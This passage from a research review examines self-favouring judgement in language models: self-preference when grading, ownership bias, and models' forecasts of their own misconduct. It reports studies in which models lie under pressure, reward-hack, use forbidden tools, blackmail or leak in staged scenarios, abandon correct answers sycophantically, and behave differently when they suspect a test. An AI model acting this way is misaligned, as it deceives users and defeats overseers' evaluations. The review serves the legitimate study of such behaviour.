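- u_v is how much higher or lower vignette v scores than its listed facts predict, and t_v is how far its gap departs from the average gap.
- w_m is how generous model m is overall, and s_m is how far its gap departs from the average gap.
- ε is the variation that remains.

The β terms are fixed effects, single numbers that apply to the whole experiment. The terms with subscripts are random effects, which treat the vignettes and models as samples from larger populations. The analysis estimates how much those populations vary. Without random effects, the analysis would count every rating as independent evidence, although ratings of the same vignette tend to resemble each other. Temkit estimated that the 8,387 scores in its main analysis, which came from only 63 test items, were worth about 870 independent ones. Versions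 of the same story also share most of their text, so a careful analyst would also add random effects for the story.

The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Accidental: "you" | Accidental: another AI | Gap | Deliberate: "you" | Deliberate: another AI | Gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 4.0 | +0.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| B | 4.4 | 3.6 | +0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
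| C | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| D | 3.5 | 4.1 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Model A rates itself 0.6 points above another AI in both kinds of case, and Model D rates itself 0.6 points below. Model C rates the two agents the same. Model B is lenient with itself about accidents but harsh with itself about deliberate concealment. These two gaps cancel, so its average gap is the same as Model C's.

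Averaged over all four models, the gap is also zero, so β₁ is 0.0. Only Model C judges itself as it judges others, but someone who published only β₁ would conclude that all four models do. The standard deviation of s_m is about 0.5 points, which means that the models' gaps differ widely. β₅, which is also an average, is −0.4 because the gap depends on intent in Model B. The value is −1.6 for Model B and zero for the other three, so −0.4 is not accurate for any of the models.

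With so few models, it is better to report each one separately. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which studies a different question, similarly estimates a fixed effect for each model and keeps random effects for participants and questions. Results from four models also provide little evidence about models in general. In the invented data, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would run from about −0.8 to +0.8.

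The experimenter can test whether background beliefs could justify Model A's 0.6 points by giving a longer track record for both agents.

### When "you" is only a role

A model can also change its judgement because the prompt assigns it a role. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song et al., 2025) used 131 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick rated each dispute from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are). In one version of the prompt, the model was to imagine being the narrator, and in another, the narrator's opponent.

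| The model's position | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

In both roles, the models shifted blame to the other side. Switching from narrator to opponent moved the average by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Neither role had anything to do with the model itself, and the prompts also gave it invented traits such as an age, country and political outlook. The experiment therefore tested role-play, but it still produced the kind of gap that a self–other test is designed to detect.

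To check whether taking a role explains the gap, an experimenter can add pairs in which the model plays somebody else. One version might begin "Imagine that you are the pharmacist" and the other "A pharmacist". If the gap is as large for the imaginary pharmacist as for the model itself, taking a role is enough to explain it.

Changing a pronoun can also change the model's role. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied how models balance honesty and kindness, using stories in which someone has baked a bad cake and asks for an opinion. When the user had tasted the cake and asked "What should I say?", the model was advising as an assistant. When the question was "What would you say?", it was acting for itself, and when the story was about two other people, it was a judge. The paper treated these framings as a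 random effect because the researchers wanted results that held across all three. A self–other test can't average over them, because the framing may cause the gap between how the model judges itself and how it judges others.

Asking the model "What would you do?" in one version of a vignette and "How well did this AI behave?" in the other changes its role from agent to judge. It is safer to make the model a judge in both. For example, both versions can say "Rate the assistant in this transcript", followed by "That assistant is you" in one and "That assistant is another AI" in the other.

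### Small changes in wording

Switching between "you" and "another AI" changes the text even when the job stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how often such changes alter a verdict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault in several versions of each of 2,939 disputes from the same Reddit forum.

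Trivial edits, such as a different location or an irrelevant extra sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the 4 to 13% of cases in which the models changed their verdicts when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%, but the retellings also dropped the forum's jargon, so the change of perspective may not be the only cause. Changing the instructions had a similar effect. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. Removing the instructions entirely changed more than half of the verdicts, and about a fifth of the replies assigned no blame.

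Averaging over many vignettes cancels most random changes in ratings, but not a change that pushes them in one direction, which can be mistaken for a self–other gap. For example, reversing the order of the two parties in Liu and colleagues' question raised Llama 4 Maverick's average by 0.34 points, nearly a third of the shift it showed when it played the narrator. A vignette test should therefore include pairs that differ only in an irrelevant way, such as "another AI" and "a different AI system". If those pairs produce gaps of 0.3 points, a self–other gap of 0.3 points is little evidence that the model judges itself by a different standard.

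Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write their variants, so they did not use it as a judge, in case it favoured its own text. The same precaution makes sense in a self–other test, where a model's preference for its own text could be mistaken for a preference for itself.

### Models that know the experiment, or refuse it

Language models are trained on text that describes many of the experiments researchers run on them. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested how much this matters by repeating classic psychology experiments with and without their names. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people secretly working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. About a third of people go along with the group.

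When the prompt presented the line-comparison task as a routine group task, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority. When the prompt called it a replication of the Asch experiment, the model followed the majority 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models hardly conformed under either description. When invented strings of symbols replaced the lines, naming the experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate from zero to 39.2%. The model may have reproduced behavior described in its training data, or it may have treated the experiment's name as an instruction to conform.

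An experimenter should keep terms such as "double standard" and "self-serving bias" out of the prompt and write new stories instead of reusing famous ones, because a model that recognises a test for self-favouritism could reproduce the well-known human result or take care to treat both agents equally. Running a small part of the test with the purpose stated would show which it does.

Bose also found that refusals can distort a comparison. In an experiment on favouritism, gpt-oss-120B was asked to divide points between members of two groups named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky. It refused 14.4% of the time when the prompt didn't name the experiment and 23.8% when it did. In the named version, adding one sentence about the model's personality cut refusals to about 2%. The remaining answers therefore came from differently filtered samples, so they weren't strictly comparable. Bose nearly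 missed this because the software had failed to recognise the curly apostrophes in refusals and had recorded those responses as formatting errors.

A model might decline to rate its own honesty but agree to rate a rival's. The experimenter should count refusals separately for each agent. To see how much they could matter, the experimenter should then calculate the gap twice, filling in the missing ratings first with the values that most enlarge it and then with the values that most reduce it. Temkit did this for the 7% of answers that the software couldn't read. The estimated effect was 0.17 standard deviations, but it could have been from 0.03 to 0.32 depending on the missing answers.

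### Models that notice a test

A short story followed by a scale from 1 to 7 looks like a test, and models sometimes say so. *SayDo* (2026) examined the written reasoning of models that faced hazardous robot tasks. The models expressed suspicion of a test in 19% of cases when they only answered a single prompt, and in 6% when they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which expressed most of these suspicions, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. In one episode, a model described the scene as a simulated evaluation in its reasoning but carried out a risky pour anyway.

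Recognizing a test could shift a model's rating in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Recognizing the test may also make little difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would.

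If suspicion of being tested raises the ratings of "you" and "another AI" equally, the gap between them stays the same. But a question about the model itself may look more like a test than a question about somebody else, which could distort the gap. Experimenters can check for this by comparing how often the visible reasoning mentions a test in each version. Asking the model afterwards is less useful because, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, a model that can identify a test when asked may not have recognised it while answering. Experimenters can also hide the rating inside ordinary work, for example by asking the model to sort assistants' answers into those that a pharmacist should check and those that can go straight to parents.

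### What the model would do

A vignette test measures how a model judges an act described to it. It can't show whether the model would give a wrong dose itself, or admit to one. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that people's answers about hypothetical dilemmas often differ from what they do in real ones, especially when the description gives little context. Models show similar mismatches. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models judged patients' responsibility for harmful behaviour much as people did, but wouldn't act on those judgements.

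A model's promises are no better as a guide to its behavior. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), AI agents committed to following their rules before a task began, and a judge model scored how firm each commitment was from 1 to 5. Every agent scored at least 4 in every run. Under pressure, the agents broke the rules in 6.2% of runs with a GLM model, 5.5% with a DeepSeek model and 2.9% with a Gemma model. Because the commitments were nearly all rated equally firm, the scores couldn't predict in which runs the agents would break the rules.

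A model could rate itself and another AI identically for hiding a wrong dose and still leave its own wrong doses uncorrected. To test for this, an experimenter has to place the error in a live conversation, once in the model's own turn and once in a text written by someone else, and count how often the model corrects each.

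## How models judge the reliability of their own work

Few experiments have used matched pairs to test how reliable a model thinks it is. Many more have asked models to grade work such as summaries, code or answers to questions, and compared the grades they gave their own work with those they gave other models' work. The gap between these grades is the usual measure of self-preference. Unlike the facts in a matched pair, however, the work being graded usually differs in more than who produced it, so much of the research has tried to determine how much of the gap is due to authorship.

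### The first reports

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. Each model compared its own summary of an article with another and picked the better one, without being told who had written either. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. After averaging over both orders, they found that the models tended to favour their own summaries.

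Human readers preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries more often than the human readers did.

GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. This suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and found that the better a model became at this, the more it preferred them. They also put the wrong author labels on the two summaries a model was comparing. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference on another set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

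### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

A model that writes better answers than its rival should prefer them. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which this explains all of a model's apparent self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B and chose its own 52.3% of the time. Llama, judging the same pairs, chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so although Qwen rated its answers higher than Llama did, it had, if anything, slightly underrated them.

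Chen and colleagues propose measuring self-preference as the share of comparisons in which a model picks its own answer, minus the share in which the panel picks that model's answer. This measure depends on the panel being right. The panel agreed with human readers in 74 of the 100 comparisons checked, so a two-point difference, like Qwen's, means little.

Small models scored very high for self-preference on this measure. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion weights, scored 41.7 points, while the version with 14 billion scored 2.1. Guessing could explain the small model's score. A model too weak to tell good answers from bad ones will pick its own about half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, guessing alone produces a score of 42 points.

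### Favouritism or guesswork

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate self-preference from the errors a judge makes because a question is hard. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a competing answer, and measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own answer anyway. They then replace that answer with a similarly bad one from a third model and measure how likely the judge is to vote for the replacement. The question is just as hard, but the judge has no answer of its own to favour, so only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference.

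For example, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers to mathematics problems 33% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 38% of the time, so it was slightly less likely to favor its own. Earlier studies would have counted all of its votes for its own wrong answers as bias. Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, about what random choice would produce.

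Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to four earlier experiments, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have measured.

The remaining self-preference was concentrated in the larger models. On general instructions, the corrected figures for the Qwen2.5 family were:

| Billions of weights | Votes for its own inferior answers | Excess over votes for others' inferior answers |
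|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

Chen and colleagues had concluded from the same kind of question that larger models are less biased. Both results can hold, because a large model seldom gives the worse answer, so favouring itself in those few cases barely changes an average over all questions. But this favouritism matters to someone who uses the model to catch its own mistakes, since those are the cases in which it has made one. In a test of knowledge across many school and university subjects, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers.

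The correction weakened the result that started the research more than any other. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 20 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for inferior summaries by other models. Each figure comes from fewer than 200 summaries, and another model, GPT-5, decided which ones were inferior. Still, the repeat does not support the idea that these two models favoured themselves.

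The remaining part may not be favouritism either. A judge may vote for a wrong answer because it rates it as correct, whichever model gave it. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only wrong answers identical to the judge's own, and got similar though noisier results. The judge may also rate its own way of explaining an answer as more convincing. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, rewriting both models' answers in the same style reduced Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score from 18.7 points to 7.2.

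### Mistakes a model can't see

A model might favour its own work less when it judges against a checklist than when it picks the better answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with 12 judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Each judge decided whether a piece of work met a single criterion, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test. A computer program could check these decisions for writing instructions and code. No program can do so for medical advice, so the researchers used a majority vote of five models.

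Each ratio is the rate at which a judge passed its own work when it had failed a criterion, divided by the same rate for work from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge wrongly passes its own work twice as often as unrelated models' work. An asterisk marks ratios that are not significantly different from 1.

| Judge | Writing instructions | Code | Medical advice |
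|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47* | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30* | 5.97 | 1.00* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98* | 1.78 | 0.93* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15* | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12* | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83* | 1.12 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged their own code too leniently but judged their own medical advice more strictly than other models' advice. So a model's self-preference can change with the task.

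GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less damning than it looks because it compares rare errors. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly. The ratio could also arise without favouritism. Suppose a model uses an incorrect paracetamol limit of 30 milligrams per kilogram. It will recommend 360 milligrams for a 12-kilogram child, and will approve that dose when it checks the answer. It would approve the same dose from any other assistant, but other assistants make this mistake less often, so most of the bad advice it approves is its own.

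Pombal and colleagues tried to rule out a related explanation, that strong models make subtler mistakes that any judge would miss. They grouped the code by how often the 12 judges assessed it correctly and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group that contained any of its failures, while gpt-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group. This analysis accounts for mistakes that are hard for every judge to spot, but not for misunderstandings peculiar to one model. The results for writing instructions are consistent with such misunderstandings, since any judge can see whether a text contains a comma, and only two of the 12 ratios on that task were clearly above 1.

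Whatever the cause, models' bias toward their own work makes their scores less accurate. In the medical test, GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points out of 100 too high, after adjusting for how generously it scored every model. A difference that size could decide which of two leading models ranks higher. Taking a majority vote of judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Asking judges to choose between two pieces of work made the bias considerably worse than asking about one at a time.

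*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the preference must have come almost entirely from the answers themselves. Pombal and colleagues found that some judges are stricter with their own medical advice, but this may partly reflect how the study measured good advice. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the five votes that decided which advice was good, so some of its own bias would be built into the measure.

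### Changing only the label

Testing whether authorship itself matters requires showing a judge the same work under different labels. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, did this with ten models, most of them released in 2026. To remove writing style from the experiment, they had the judges rate only sets of story ingredients, and nobody wrote any stories. Each ingredient was a one-sentence description of an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model received a list of 200 ingredients and picked the 20 it thought most useful for a single story, and it did this 30 times.

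Each model's choices were still recognisable. In 51% of cases, a simple program correctly identified which of the ten models had picked a set, compared with 10% by chance. The judges rated every set from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much its ingredients depended on one another, and whether it contained a story worth telling.

In the first experiment, the sets carried no labels. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average ratings than other models' sets, but the difference was statistically clear for only three of them. Two others clearly rated their own sets lower. Much of this reflected the quality of the sets. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, favoured its own sets by more than a point, but nearly every other judge also rated them among the best.

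Chae and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects model that controlled for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's sets, and still found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This came from Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given nearly everything one of two adjacent scores and so barely distinguished between sets. Without those two models, the average was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

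Opposite biases can average to zero, as they did in the invented example of Models A to D. When Chae and colleagues let the effect differ between judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 points. The models as a group therefore no longer show blind self-preference, but individual judges may still have favoured or penalised their own sets.

The second experiment added labels. For each judge, the researchers chose 40 pairs of sets, one its own and one another model's, that it had rated almost equally without labels. They then showed it each set separately, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. No label named a model, so a product's reputation couldn't influence the ratings.

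| Who picked the set | Label "your own" | Label "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The authorship label changed ratings by about 0.43 points, and the true author made no difference. The label's effect was larger for originality (0.53 points) than for coherence (0.29). This comparison is closer to a matched pair than anything else in the research on self-preference.

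The judges had already rated the same sets blind, so Chae and colleagues could also tell whether a judge was raising its ratings of its own sets or lowering its ratings of other models' sets. The first column of figures below shows the difference between a judge's blind ratings of its own sets and those of other models, before any correction for quality. The other two columns show how each label changed the judge's ratings.

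| Judge | Blind gap | Change with "your own" | Change with "another language model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
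| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

All ten judges rated sets higher under the label "your own" than under "another language model". Compared with their ratings of unlabelled sets, six judges gave higher ratings under "your own" and lower ratings under "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings under "your own", while GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings under "another language model". Llama 4 Maverick gave lower ratings under either label, so adding a sentence about the author may itself shift ratings a little.

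This may not be a double standard, because a judge may have assumed, as with "another AI", that the unnamed model was weaker than itself. This explanation is strongest for the penalty on "another language model". An experimenter could test it by adding a label such as "a leading language model". If the penalty shrank, assumptions about the unnamed model would explain it.

The defence is weaker for Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they didn't know who had picked the sets, they rated their own well below everyone else's, but telling them that a set was their own raised its rating. Their blind ratings contradict any belief in their own talent that would justify the increase. The judge can also see all 20 ingredients, so knowing who picked them should add little.

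Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that the models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the label "your own" raised the overall rating by 0.20 points and the novelty rating by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12. A simple bias in favour of their own work would not lower the feasibility rating. The models may associate work labelled "your own" with being more original and less practical, and rate it accordingly.

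Chae and colleagues' blind result seems to conflict with *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, in which hiding names hardly helped. The difference probably comes from the material being judged. A medical answer reflects its author's writing habits and views about medicine, and a judge that shares them will favor it. A set of ingredients chosen from a common list contains no prose and little opinion. Unless the set is labeled, the judge has little basis for preferring it except its quality.

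### The same answer in a different turn

In ordinary use, an assistant's answer appears in its own turn, with no label saying whose it is, and the user asks "are you sure?" *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested how placing an answer in the model's turn affects the model's confidence in it. The test used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, each with four options. In one version of the prompt, an option appeared in the model's turn, as if the model had just chosen it, and the user asked how confident it was in "your answer". In the other, the user's message contained the question and the chosen option, and asked about "the answer".

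The experiment tested small and large versions of three open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with a shorter check on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models expressed their confidence in three ways. The table shows how many percentage points more confident they were, on average, when the option appeared in their own turn.

| Measure of confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering "true" when asked if the option is correct | 15.8 | 7.6 |
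| A stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| A choice of words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Models varied widely around the average. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, Qwen3-30B was 35 points more confident in an answer in its own turn than in one in the user's turn, while Llama-3.1-70B was only 1.5 points more confident. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, should have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in an answer that comes from the user.

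Part of the gap can be defended. These models answer between 58% and 83% of the questions correctly, whereas a random option is right 25% of the time, so a model can reasonably assume that it had good reasons for an answer in its own turn. Here the assumption was false because the researchers had inserted every option, right or wrong, but nothing in the prompt revealed this. However, the model also had the question and could have worked out the answer again. Some wrong options that received close to zero confidence in the user's message received up to 60% in the model's own turn, so the models were apparently relying on where an answer appeared when they could have checked it.

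The proposed remedy is to move a model's answer into the user's message before asking the model how sure it is. The paracetamol app could open a fresh conversation, present the question and the dose of 360 milligrams as something a user wants checked, and ask how likely the dose is to be right. This needs no retraining. In the experiment, it improved calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. The average mismatch fell from 61 points to 43 when models stated percentages, and from 50 to 24 when they chose words.

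Those figures somewhat overstate how well the remedy works. Three of the four options for each question were wrong, and the models were far too confident in all of them. The four confidences for a question should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answer was in the model's own turn, and to between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's. When models are this overconfident, anything that lowers their confidence in every option will improve calibration, even if it does not improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The tests without answer options, in which models judged one answer to each question, are more encouraging. Calibration in these tests was also better on average when the answer was in the user's message, by 8 to 14 points for school mathematics and by 6 to 8 points for questions that invite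 common misconceptions.

### Why the experiments disagree about labels

Chae and colleagues found that a label alone is enough to change a model's ratings. This seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues' finding that explicit attribution matters little compared with implicit attribution.

The two results are closer in size than the teams' descriptions suggest. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, a model's average ratings under different stated authors usually differed by no more than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 5% of the range. The label effect in the story experiment was 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 7% of the range. Khullar and colleagues called the effect weak in comparison with the much bigger effect of position. The team behind the story experiment, which had thousands of ratings of matched sets to measure the effect, compared it with zero and called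 it a bias.

The material being judged may explain some of the remaining difference. Khullar and colleagues' comparison of labels used insecure code, where a judge can identify the flaw. There is no correct answer to how original a set of story ingredients is, so a judge without a firm view has more reason to rely on a hint about the author. Earlier verdicts likewise influenced Temkit's models more when the models were unsure. Code also carries traces of whoever wrote it, so a model may reject a false label, but it has far less reason to doubt a label on a set of ingredients from a shared list.

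Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results are inconclusive because their two prompts differed both in the position of the answer and in the use of the words "your answer". The results still suggest that position can matter even when a model didn't produce the text, although Khullar and colleagues mostly saw little effect in that case. Perhaps a model accepts a single letter such as "B" as its own more easily than a page of somebody else's code. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the same models both single-letter answers and code, and varying the wording and position independently for each.

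## How models judge their own honesty and conduct

A model asked about its own conduct often has to predict whether it would lie, give in to pressure or break a rule. This differs from grading its own summary or judging an act that someone has described, where the model can read what it is judging. Most of the evidence concerns these predictions, which researchers can check by putting the model in the situation many times and counting how often it behaves each way.

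Verdicts are harder to check, and a model's judgement of the other agent may be skewed. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) had Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, rate the motives of a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for invented services. When the doctor reported the fraud, the model rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did on a six-point scale, and his wish to harm the colleague lower. Four Claude models also judged him more kindly than people did. But when the doctor kept quiet, Gemma rated even his good motives lower than people did. So a model that praises itself for speaking up may praise others just as much for doing the same.

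### Nine tests of what models do

The most thorough check of models' forecasts is by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how models behave in nine evaluations, asked the models to predict the results, and then asked them the same question about "capable AI agents in general".

Several of the evaluations test honesty and rule-following by measuring how often a model lies or uses a forbidden tool under pressure, gives up a correct answer when a user objects (sycophancy), or picks an exam answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points (reward hacking). One uses staged scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. Two use a simulated airline help desk, where a customer keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. One of these counts how often the model gives in, and the other counts how often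 it passes the customer to a human. The last two evaluations measure exam accuracy and demographic bias in decisions about things like loans and jobs.

The study has twelve model entries. Six are small or mid-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six come from testing Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without written reasoning.

Every evaluation has several conditions, such as different exam subjects or kinds of pressure, and the model forecasts a rate for each. Blandfort and Pawar score the forecasts in two ways. The correlation r measures whether the model forecasts higher rates in the conditions where the behaviour is more common. It is 1 for a perfect linear match and around 0 when the forecasts have no linear relationship to the measured rates. A model that gives the same forecast for every condition also scores 0. The signed bias is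 the average forecast minus the average measured rate. If a model predicts 10%, 20% and 30% where the true rates are 50%, 60% and 70%, its correlation is 1 but its bias is −40 percentage points.

### One subject in the sycophancy test

In the sycophancy test, each condition is one exam subject. Llama 3.3 70B answers 20 multiple-choice questions in that subject. After each answer, the user insists that a different option is correct. Only the questions that Llama first got right count. If it got 15 right and then abandoned six of them, its rate for the subject would be 6/15, or 40%. (These two counts are invented.)

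Llama then receives a description of the situation, without the exam questions, and is asked in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. It gave zero for every subject. In Blandfort and Pawar's illustrated example, it also gave zero when asked about a capable AI assistant.

In another version, Llama saw each exam question together with the user's objection and predicted its own response. The average of these predictions was its forecast for the subject. This raised the correlation with its actual behaviour to +0.20. The other models' average rate of giving in on each subject predicted Llama's rate better, with a correlation of +0.37.

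### How well the forecasts did

The same pattern holds across the study. The correlations below are averages over the combinations of model and evaluation that gave usable data.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| The model about capable AI agents, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model about itself, given its record in other conditions | +0.19 |
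| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, given the same record | +0.28 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model about capable AI agents, shown the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the exact test items (average) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | +0.53 |

Models did better when they could see the test items, but asking them about themselves rather than a generic agent didn't help. With the items in view, they did about equally well on both questions, scoring 0.03 lower on average on the self question (confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03). Claude Sonnet 4 also made better use of a model's record than the model itself did.

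These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because no model would have distinctive tendencies to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in exam accuracy is specific to a model, compared with about 97% for breaking the airline's policy. If models knew their own tendencies, it should be clear in the airline test, yet the correlation was +0.01 when they were given a description and +0.11 when they were given the test items. This evidence is limited, since the airline test had only seven conditions and the models saw only the start of each conversation.

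The larger models were not clearly better at this. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

### A shift in the flattering direction

The word "you" changed the models' forecasts but didn't make them more accurate. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misconduct, models forecast a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for capable AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points.

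The table shows where this comes from. Its first two columns of figures give the signed bias of forecasts made from a description, always measured against the model's own behaviour. All figures are in percentage points, and some differences look off by one point because of rounding.

| Behaviour | Bias, "you" | Bias, "capable AI agents" | Difference | Difference with exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
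| Giving up a correct answer | −8 | +5 | −13 | −8 |
| Picking a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 | −32 | −5 |
| Breaking the airline's policy | −12 | −5 | −6 | −8 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 | −6 | −11 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 | −13 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | −33 | −17 | −17 | −15 |
| Passing the customer to a human | −38 | −11 | −27 | −5 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | −8 | −15 | +7 | +2 |
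| Demographic bias | −2 | −5 | +3 | 0 |

Blandfort and Pawar use the exam results to reject the explanation that "you" simply makes models give smaller numbers. A high rate there is to the model's credit, and models forecast a higher rate for themselves than for other agents. On demographic bias, where neither direction is flattering, the wording made almost no difference.

I would put less weight on this argument than they do, partly because it depends on a rise of 7 points in a single evaluation, or 2 points with the items in view. The airline test also complicates the argument, because naming the model lowered the forecast for passing a customer to a human by 27 points, although this isn't misconduct and the study doesn't count it as such. Perhaps models treat a handover as a failure to help, in which case the flattering explanation is still possible.

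A model can be right to forecast less misconduct for itself than for other AI agents if it really does behave better. For reward hacking, the models' self-forecasts were only 2 points too low, and most of the gap between the two forecasts arose because the one for AI agents was far above what these models did. For the other five kinds of misconduct, the self-forecasts were 8 to 42 points too low, so better conduct can't fully justify them. Overall, the forecasts for a generic agent were less biased than the self-forecasts (−7 points against −19) but no more precise, missing the true rate by an average of 27 points, compared with 25 for the self-forecasts.

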